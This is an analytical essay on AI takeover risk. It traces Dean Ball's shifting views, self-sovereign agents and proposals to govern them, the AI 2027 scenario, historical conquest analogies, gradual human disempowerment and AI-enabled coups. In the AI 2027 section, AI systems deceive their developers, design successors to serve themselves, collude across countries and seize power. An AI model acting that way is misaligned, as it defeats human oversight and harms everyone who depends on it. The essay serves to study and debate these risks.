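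Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gave Ball credit for explaining his reasons, which he thinks few sceptics do. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 161 Part 2*, thought Ball was wrong about intelligence and had misunderstood parts of Yudkowsky's position. He suggested that Ball's trust in muddling through comes largely from his view of intelligence, which leads him to expect a margin for error. If so, the two halves of Ball's essay are not independent, because if he is wrong about what a superintelligence could do, he also loses his main reason for being relaxed about alignment mistakes.

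A caveat in the essay supports the same conclusion. Ball asks readers to imagine Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's AI model that is better than most people at most mental work done on a computer. In this scenario, much of America's critical infrastructure and many of its large organisations depend on Claude 10, and life without it is hard to imagine. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data that include clear evidence of this dependence and of humanity's intellectual inferiority to Claude 10. Ball writes that "we do not know" how much harder alignment would become.

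He offers this as a caveat about alignment, but it also affects the four obstacles. A system that took over Claude 10's duties would already have access to infrastructure and the private knowledge of large organisations, and the people overseeing it would be reluctant to switch it off. Ball does not discuss in his essay whether a misaligned Claude 11 would still fail.

He adds a reason the problem might arrive late. In his experience, models tend to underrate their own abilities, because most of the writing about AI in their training data describes older and weaker systems. This tendency would offer less protection if training data caught up or if a model could measure its abilities by using them.

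### From "quite low" to "entirely possible"

Ball was already sceptical in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in December 2025. He largely did not believe in the threat of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity, though he put the odds at "quite low" rather than zero. He thought that an AI seeking power would do better to create economic value than to use force, and that armies were adopting AI too slowly for a military coup by AI to seem realistic. But he called AI-assisted research on biological weapons "a real threat model, obviously", as quoted in Wiblin's summary of the conversation.

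He was also impatient with the phrase "loss of control". He said humanity had lost control of technology 50,000 years ago, or 200 years ago by a conservative estimate. When he was still arguing against the phrase in March 2026, Mowshowitz answered with the example of the investment company BlackRock. Nobody directs every detail of how it invests its capital, but if the government forbade it to buy houses, it would stop. Mowshowitz's point was that people keep control in the sense that matters as long as they can give such an order and expect it to be obeyed.

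In June, shortly before he joined OpenAI, Ball still leaned towards the view that AI systems that improve AI would bring continuous progress rather than a sudden jump. But he wanted to "measure twice and cut once", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026). He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission publicly assure companies that they could agree on a narrowly defined slowdown without being prosecuted as a cartel. Ball kept the right to publish his own opinions while at OpenAI.

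Ball was still optimistic soon after the Hugging Face break-in. "With even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", he wrote on 3 August, as quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026). Mowshowitz replied on the podcast that good odds would take much more than moderate prudence, including international cooperation with little precedent. Ball had nevertheless signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of leading AI companies ask governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to. He said the slowdown the signers had in mind would be temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it was at the time.

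Ball's tone changed in a personal essay at the beginning of September, where he used the phrase "loss of control" in earnest. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", a sentence Axios quoted the following week.

### Agents that nobody owns

The September essay's argument depends on the difference between rogue and self-sovereign agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue, but they did not copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other computers. They kept running on OpenAI's machines, so somebody could have cut the power as a last resort.

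A self-sovereign agent pays for its own computing power and has no human owner who can switch it off. Ball took the term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. She and her co-authors list four characteristics: the agent decides for itself what to do, obtains its own resources, can move between computing providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools to its surroundings. Ball thinks today's leading systems may already have these abilities. He expects such agents to work in large groups, which he compared to "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". They would not all have to be rogue, since some might earn their money honestly.

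He calls their arrival inevitable. Several of the abilities make an agent valuable to customers, so companies will keep developing them. Even a good alignment method would not prevent such agents, because nobody can impose it on every AI company in the world. Some people, a few of them wealthy, have also told him they intend to release such agents deliberately.

These reasons make it likely that some self-sovereign agents will exist, but they are weaker evidence that there will be many. Ball admits he has no idea how many the economy could support. There might be few if agents found it hard to earn more than they cost to run. A handful of them would be a nuisance, but a population that kept growing would be much harder to reverse.

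Ball's main proposed response is to give each agent a permanent, unique identifier, much as American children receive Social Security numbers. An agent working for a person would be traceable to that person, who would answer for negligence or abuse. If an agent with no human behind it committed crimes, the authorities could use its identifier to freeze its assets and shut it out of legitimate business, while law-abiding agents could go on trading. People could still post anonymously online, but nobody could anonymously rent computing power on a large scale.

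Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would leave them no way to survive except crime, and he compares such a ban to the War on Drugs. But he wants to make it hard for them to buy land or operate machinery, and he told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that the law should explicitly stop AI systems from owning property. Taken literally, this would conflict with his aim of leaving agents a lawful way to survive, because an agent that may not own money cannot lawfully pay for its computing power. He then mentioned real estate and changes to the physical world, so he probably meant a narrower rule.

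The plan would work best on agents doing lawful business. A criminal agent could use a stolen identity or pay a person to act for it, as human criminals do, and any country that ignored the system could become a refuge for such agents. Ball knows the plan is far from ready. He doubts the United States has the institutional strength to try it, and he thinks a project led by the federal government would probably fail because Americans distrust official identification schemes.

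### What is left of the March argument

| Position in March 2026 | Status by autumn | What Ball said later |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is neither knowledge nor omnipotence | Unaddressed | He has not withdrawn it, and the September essay does not depend on the opposite |
| Complex systems need testing, and much knowledge is hidden or tacit | Unaddressed | The September essay is about survival online, where both matter less |
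| The need for capital stands in an AI's way | Weakened | He expects some agents to pay their own costs, but does not say that they could finance a takeover |
| Human oversight stands in an AI's way | Weakened | The institutions needed to identify and restrain such agents do not yet exist |
| Alignment looks tractable and on course for the coming years | Dropped | It is an unsolved problem, and nobody could impose a solution on every company |
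| No pauses or bans | Partly dropped | Governments should be able to slow AI down, and perhaps advances should slow for six to twelve months |
| A misaligned AI with no AI-specific safeguards would fail to take over | Not repeated | A loss of control is "entirely possible" |
| Extinction is highly unlikely | Kept, in milder words | The end of human existence is not likely |

The conclusions of Ball's two essays are consistent. Agents that nobody can shut down might survive for years as a kind of organised crime without ever governing anything. Humans would have lost control of those agents, and the damage might be severe, but the agents would not have taken over.

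Even so, the argument for the March conclusion is now weaker. It relied on four obstacles in combination, and Ball has less confidence than he did in two of them, capital and oversight. In the illustration with independent obstacles at 50 per cent each, an AI that was certain to get past two would see its chance of passing all four in one attempt rise from 6 to 25 per cent. Ball has not gone that far, since earning enough to pay for computing power is much easier than financing a takeover.

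In March Ball said that much of TSMC's knowledge exists only in the company as a whole. He did not revisit this obstacle, but by September he expected groups of agents to have hierarchies, bureaucracies and something like an institutional culture. Such a group could accumulate tacit knowledge of its own, so the comparison with a lone child in ancient Greece fits it poorly. It would still need practical experience, which for chip-making means years in real factories.

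It is hard to tell how far Ball changed his mind. He admitted in September that he had discussed self-sovereign AI frankly only in private, partly because he feared being called a doomer, especially in 2024 and 2025. He apologised for this and said it had been obvious for years that such agents would arrive. The essays may therefore differ partly because he had become more candid. New evidence probably played a part too, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened between them. He also told Berruezo that the industry was finding it harder to guarantee how a newly trained model would behave. Advanced models can now reason more without writing down the steps, which leaves less for people to inspect.

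Ball still rejects fatalism. In his October lecture at Harvard he attacked the "sense of inevitability" about machines displacing people, although he had called self-sovereign agents inevitable a month earlier. The two views are compatible, he had explained to Berruezo, because a development may be unavoidable while the laws that govern it remain a choice. The Harvard Crimson reported that he expected incidents to grow "in severity, scale, and speed" but also pointed out that people had lost less power and fewer jobs than believers in displacement would have predicted. In March he had insisted on keeping the principles of classical liberalism, such as private property and individual liberty. At Harvard, in a lecture that OpenAI later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he conceded that many of liberalism's basic tenets might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete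 humans.

Ball's view on extinction has changed less, though his wording is milder. In March he called it "highly unlikely", while in September he said only that he did not think it likely. The first phrase suggests a chance of a few per cent at most, but the second fits any chance below about 50 per cent. Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, could also say that extinction is not likely. Ball gave no number in either essay.

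## The case for a takeover after people hand over the work

People could give AI systems the work of the economy, the laboratories and the armed forces because the systems do it well, then discover that they cannot take it back. A takeover that happened this way might not need a scientific miracle. Ball's four obstacles would be much lower, because people would already have given the AI money, private knowledge and authority.

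### The stages of "AI 2027"

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, leading forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it hands over more and more of its work to AI. OpenBrain's successive AI systems are numbered from Agent-0 to Agent-5.

| Date in the scenario | What people hand over | What still holds the AI back |
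|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Much routine coding | It loses its way in long tasks and needs close management |
| March 2027 | All coding | Experiments need computing power, and people still choose the direction of research |
| September 2027 | AI research and the company's cybersecurity | People can barely follow the work, but they could stop using the system |
| Late 2027 | Advice to politicians, officials and generals | People could probably still switch it off |
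| 2028 | Weapons development, much of the military and the planning of robot factories | It needs formal permission, which people almost always give |
| 2029 | Nearly everything else | Nothing effective |

OpenBrain automates its own research first, which is why the later stages follow so quickly. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means the company makes ten weeks' worth of algorithmic progress in one week. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

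The scenario includes the kind of bottlenecks Ball describes. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but this makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December Agent-5 might be able to seize power openly, but people could still switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead. It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. The American and Chinese systems eventually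 strike a deal at humanity's expense, and in 2030, with robots running the economy, their joint successor kills almost everyone. AI 2027 also has an alternative ending, in which the committee decides to slow down and humans remain in control.

*AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as wildly superintelligent by 2028, but maintains that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as politically skilled as a typical corporate lobbyist. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. The argument can still hold if most of the details turn out to be wrong. It mainly requires that people trust the AI before they can verify its aims, and give it real power because of that trust.

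For two years Agent-5 gains power by creating economic value, which is how Ball expects an AI to gain it. Ball offered this as a reason to doubt that AI would become humanity's enemy, but he told 80,000 Hours that if he was right, it would be very hard to tell a world that had solved alignment from one that had not. AI would be creating a lot of wealth in both. An AI's good behaviour while it still needs people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needs them.

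### Millions of copies and a few hundred conquistadors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might defeat humanity through their numbers even if none of them was smarter than a person. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

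If training takes *C* calculations and each copy needs *r* calculations per second, those computers could run *C* / (*r* × 31.5 million) copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With *C* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴, that is about 320 million copies. *AI 2027* gives a similar figure. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies in June 2027, so all of it could run about four million. At 30 to 50 times human speed, those four million would do the work of roughly 125 to 210 million people.

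This is a better comparison than Ball's lone child in ancient Greece, but a workforce of that size is still not a country. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. They run on machines that people can disconnect, and they need people or robots to keep the electricity on. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger after a handover than before one.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a moderate lead in technology and skill at strategy and diplomacy can be enough for a small group to defeat a far larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized some of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean with a small Portuguese fleet.

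Local allies were essential to the Spanish. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital came from local peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI could similarly gain power by helping one group of people against another. In *AI 2027*, the rivalry between America and China is much of the reason AI gains power.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Smallpox devastated the Aztecs during the war, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. Disease did not help Afonso in the same way, which is partly why Kokotajlo included him, but Afonso won control of ports and sea routes, not of the Indian interior. All three cases are also successes. They show that a small force can win, but estimating how often would require a fair sample that included the many expeditions that failed. The Spanish could also get reinforcements from a homeland their enemies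 could not attack, whereas an AI would depend on data centres inside the countries it was trying to control.

### Does Ball have to believe that AI will stall?

A commenter on Ball's March essay accused him of arguing for the wrong claim. The commenter said that predicting the exact position of every river on a planet is far harder than anything the AI does in *AI 2027*, where it relies on ordinary politics, industrial construction and weapons. The commenter concluded that Ball's real claim must be that AI will "hit a wall" before it can automate the whole economy. In the commenter's view, Ball should therefore say which economic tasks he thinks AI will never be able to do, and change his mind if it later does them.

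This is only partly fair. Ball says in the essay that he doubts AI will replace all or most human labour, but also that he doesn't know what will happen to jobs. He presents this as a separate issue, not as a premise of his argument against a takeover.

Even so, the commenter found a gap in Ball's argument. Ball expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade. If those machines did the work of chip engineers, bankers and civil servants, they would acquire much of the hidden and tacit knowledge that he thinks an AI would lack. He needs to explain why a misaligned AI in that position would still fail.

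Ball could answer that people may refuse to give AI the final say even when it can do all the work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he hoped for a government in which AI does the technical administration and people make the political decisions. He said AI might be far better at planning a military campaign, but that whether to fight and what outcome to seek feel like human decisions. This position is compatible with continued AI progress, but it requires people to keep the ability to overrule systems whose work they may no longer understand. Ball's essay doesn't explain how they would do that.

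### The reply from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slow handover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is often the slowest. For example, factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

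Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they expect adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes can kill people. They think more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI. Ball is sympathetic to their view. He takes "normal" to mean that AI will follow the usual pattern of invention and adoption, in which people influence the result, and he points out that they don't mean AI will be boring or predictable.

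They also argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good reply to stories about an AI that destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally, since such a system would probably fail its early trials. It is a weaker reply to *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 passes its trials because it understands what people want to see. The reply works there only if people can detect that kind of deception.

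In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with people who wrote *AI 2027*. They all expected AI to remain a normal technology until it could match people in every area. They also agreed that AI with that ability would no longer be normal if companies built and deployed it in the next few years, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when such AI will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it.

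Slow adoption affects when a takeover might happen more than whether it could. If the handover takes 20 years instead of three, people will have much more time to notice and correct problems. But they could still end up as dependent on AI as the people in *AI 2027*, unless they use that time to make sure they can take the work back.

### How far the handover has gone in software

AI companies are quickly handing work over to their models. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also estimated in a September post that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate is less certain than the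 code figure because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work in mid-August for each day its human researchers worked. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

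METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons of public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months.

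Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested much faster progress. They wrote that if the trend kept accelerating, AI might by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability. At the rate METR currently measures, public models would by then complete tasks that take a person about 60 hours, with only 50 per cent reliability. The scenario is about unreleased models, which may be better, but on this measure actual progress seems to be well behind it.

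Models also do worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise Kapoor. They matter for *AI 2027* because OpenBrain can hand over research as well as coding only once its AI has good judgement about what to research.

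There is also evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration in benchmark scores fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

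This report had a large effect on the forecasts of the *AI 2027* team, which have moved several times:

- At publication, 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.
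- In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. It also counted one clear miss, since China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects as the scenario predicted.
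- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. A surprise that large is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust their models less. The dates also cover only when AI would gain certain abilities, not when governments or factories would hand over control.

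The argument from slow adoption is weak when applied to AI companies. Their employees are unusually willing to use AI, their work is already digital, and they can automate their own research without persuading any customers. If the first dangerous step is letting a misaligned AI design its successor, a company could take it before most of the economy has changed much.

Software companies elsewhere are also adopting AI quickly. The AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

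### Factories and armies are slower

In *AI 2027*, the special zones where AI directs construction are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, or about 45,000 a month. Production would have to increase 22-fold to match the scenario, which would take about four and a half years if it doubled every year. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of machine.

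Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much faster expansion because superintelligent systems would manage it and because governments would treat it as a wartime emergency. In the Second World War, the United States turned car factories over to making planes and tanks. The authors also point out that a modern car factory needs less than a year to turn out cars weighing about as much as the factory itself. But it does not make another car factory, which also needs machine tools, electronics and a building. (Whether AI could eventually run all this without people is a separate question.)

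Kahn reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that AI models increasingly help control robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. This makes the risk less confined to computers, but AI is still far from running an industrial economy.

Ball's case about the military rests partly on his time in government, when he worried that the armed forces were adopting AI too slowly. Different companies make the military's equipment, and much of it cannot exchange data. He told 80,000 Hours that connecting everything will take 15 to 20 years or more, even if efforts to build a common system succeed. The United States plans to keep some of its nuclear submarines in service until the 2050s.

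Wiblin replied that a navy could hand decisions to an AI without replacing its submarines. An AI that advised the commanders or wrote their orders would not need a connection to every engine and torpedo. This is a good objection, because an AI adviser can spread much faster than new hardware. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff. The platform doesn't give an AI command of any weapons, but it shows that old equipment doesn't limit how fast its users can come to rely on AI.

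Ball's other argument is about incentives. He doubts that leaders in a democracy would ever want to hand control of the government to AI, though he finds autocracies harder to predict. He also expects people to want "at least the illusion of human control" over their organisations. He probably concedes more here than he intended, since people could keep that illusion after losing actual control. In *AI 2027*, presidents and generals keep their titles and formally approve each step, but they depend so heavily on AI advice that their approval no longer limits what the AI does.

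*AI 2027* also predicts that the Pentagon will adopt AI slowly at first, and like Ball it attributes this to bureaucracy and procurement rules. It differs from Ball on what would happen if leaders believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The war in Ukraine suggests that armies can change quickly under such pressure. By its government's count, Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to about two million in 2024. However, human pilots still flew most of them, so even a country fighting for its survival expanded its use of machines much faster than it gave up control over them.

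## The case for a gradual loss of human power

Governments, companies and cultures serve most people tolerably well. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions have always needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they could not neglect people too badly without harming themselves. People easily overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it. If AI did the work instead, people could keep all their formal rights and still lose most of their influence.

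Humans could gradually lose power without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. A company that requires close human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers and officials may fall behind its rivals.

### How losses in one area spread to others

Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI did most of the work, households would earn much less in wages, and more of the economy could go into things that people never asked for, such as ever larger computing centres.

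People might not feel poorer as they lose power. Suppose half of an economy serves human consumers and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other half serves AI operations and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years the human part is 2.4 times its original size but makes up only 12 per cent of the economy. People are much richer but have lost most of their say over where land, energy and investment go. If AI operations then outbid people for land and energy, people could also become poorer in absolute terms.

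Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers usually declines with them. This limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the limit would weaken if AI systems could preserve and spread ideas without human followers. Their early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems. The example shows that such patterns can survive in AI systems, but the harm was small and Microsoft changed its product, so it doesn't show that people are unable to control them.

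A healthy institution may rescue an unhealthy one, as when governments regulate companies, but the unhealthy one can also influence the healthy one. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape public policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry that earned most of a country's income would have more money to spend on such influence, and the people resisting it would have less.

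### A state that lives off data centres

A hypothetical government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 of them from wages. A school programme that costs 5 units a year would eventually raise wages by a fifth. Wage tax would then rise by 16 units a year, so the programme would more than pay for itself. If AI did most of the work, and the government collected 90 units from data centres and only 10 from wages, the same programme would still cost 5 units a year but bring in only 2.

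The government might still pay for the schools because voters want them or because ministers think education is good in itself, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so. It also has less financial reason to avoid repression. If a crackdown caused strikes and emigration that reduced wages by a fifth, the first government would lose 16 units and the second only 2.

The second government might also need fewer people to enforce its decisions. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks.

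Governments could respond by taxing data centres and paying everyone an income. This could keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their livelihood, while the state would no longer need their work or taxes. It might instead need the goodwill of a few companies that could build their next data centre elsewhere.

The closest real examples are "rentier states", which live mainly off income such as oil revenue. Their governments can tax people lightly and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Researchers dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general effect, but Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy,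 though it was already one before the oil was found. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so full automation may have a larger effect than oil has had.

### Ball's version of the worry

Ball shares much of this worry, since he too thinks AI might let rulers govern without many people's cooperation. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, he cites the philosopher David Hume's observation that only popular opinion supports rulers. He also borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who played a leading part in writing the US Constitution. Madison used the phrase for written limits on power, which he doubted would be enough to prevent tyranny.

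Ball had this concern before he joined OpenAI. In the interview 80,000 Hours published in December 2025, he said he expected GDP to be much higher by 2040, but he did not think this guaranteed that people would be better off. He thought growth had usually been good for people because capital and labour needed each other, and that technology could upset that balance. He described a "dark" future in which AI does nearly all the mental work. In that future, a few people live off positions the law reserves for humans, such as courtroom lawyer, and most others are left with care work, religion or sex work.

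This is compatible with his doubt that a violent takeover would succeed. An AI that seizes power has to take money and authority from people who resist, but in a gradual loss people hand both over for ordinary business reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that companies, not countries, had been the most successful conquerors of modern times. He also suggested that AI might become a character in world history much as "the market" already is, with incentives that people only partly determine.

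Ball's hope that AI will handle administration while people make the political decisions fits this argument less well. His model is the early United States, when the federal government had about 1,000 employees. But human officials can question an order or apply a rule with discretion, so they are one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. The early federal government also had little power over its citizens, whereas an automated one could be extremely powerful while remaining small.

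Ball's October lecture at Harvard, published in adapted form on 18 November, was about whether people can still prevent such an outcome. He attacked a "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments because it will become better at it than people. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said people in the industry believe this because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it would be good. He thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of how its institutions should work, and he wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

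Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable either, but they believe nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. They differ from Ball mainly in emphasis, since he stresses choice and they stress the competitive pressure on those who choose differently. Which matters more depends on how much human control reduces efficiency. If it makes a company 2 per cent less efficient, customers or regulators can easily insist on it. If it makes the company ten times slower, any country that insists on it puts itself at a serious disadvantage, and an international agreement becomes much more important.

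### People who seize power with AI

A small group could also use obedient AI to take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the same fact as Ball, that anyone who seizes a state has so far needed many people to cooperate. They are most concerned about AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law, whether that loyalty is open or secretly built in. They also worry that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

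To reduce these risks, they recommend that developers and governments set rules against using AI to seize power, and train systems to follow them. Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties in the systems. They also say that several bodies should have access to advanced capabilities so that they can check one another, and that outsiders should know what the systems can do and who is using them.

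These measures would do less about a gradual loss of power, in which no one breaks the rules. Such a loss can still make a sudden, illegal seizure of power easier, because a would-be dictator has fewer people to persuade once automation has replaced most soldiers and officials.

Ball worries about the power of AI companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion, according to Wiblin's summary of their conversation. But he also rejects a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions, so he does not want to spread power as widely as possible. He looks to the American founders, who tried to set ambitious people against one another so that nobody could dominate the rest. *Introducing Intelligence Age* offers this as a principle and leaves the design of the institutions to later work.

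### Votes, property and past experience

The simplest objection is that people would still have votes, property and courts. Political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work or serve in the army, yet democratic governments treat them generously, largely because they vote.

However, pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still depends on those workers. If the state depended on hardly anyone, elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean. Voters would struggle to judge decisions that their representatives did not understand.

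Property also has a mixed record of protecting its owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who observed that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, which suggests that ownership would preserve people's comfort better than their influence. People who own nothing would have neither comfort nor influence.

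Others point out that earlier automation raised living standards and created new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI could learn to do that too, along with any new jobs that automation created. This is a good reason to doubt that the past is a reliable guide, provided AI does become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If people continued to prefer human teachers, nurses or judges, humans would keep some work and some bargaining power.

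Ball thinks the historical record is less reassuring than optimists suppose, and gives the agricultural revolution as an example. On the account he finds persuasive, early farmers were shorter, ate worse and had weaker bones than the hunter-gatherers before them. Landowners gained enormous power, while most people did exhausting work under their control. He told 80,000 Hours that he was no expert and that researchers dispute this account.

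Skeletons are imperfect evidence of health, because one with signs of disease may belong to someone strong enough to survive it for years, while a person who died of it quickly may leave no trace. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because landowners still needed peasants. But farming supports far more people on the same land, so farming societies could have displaced their neighbours even if the average farmer was worse off. If so, farming spread because it was competitive, not because it was good for people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear the same could happen with AI.

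### Whether aligned AI would protect people

AI systems that share human values might notice the problem and help to solve it. One proposal from Kulveit and colleagues is to create AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But an AI aligned with its owner would serve its owner's interests, so a company's system might be honest, obey the law and still lobby very effectively for rules that let the company replace more staff. Giving everyone a delegate would help only if poor people's delegates were about as capable as those of large companies.

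An AI aligned with humanity as a whole might do better, but people would then have to decide how much authority to give it. That question became a public argument in November 2026, when Axios reported that AI executives were pushing back against the view, which it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quoted both and replied that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people.

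OpenAI responded on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-signed. The post calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This goes further than asking for obedient systems, because it treats the gap in ability as a danger in itself. The company also benefits from presenting continued development as compatible with human control, since it says in the same post that building smarter AI is imperative.

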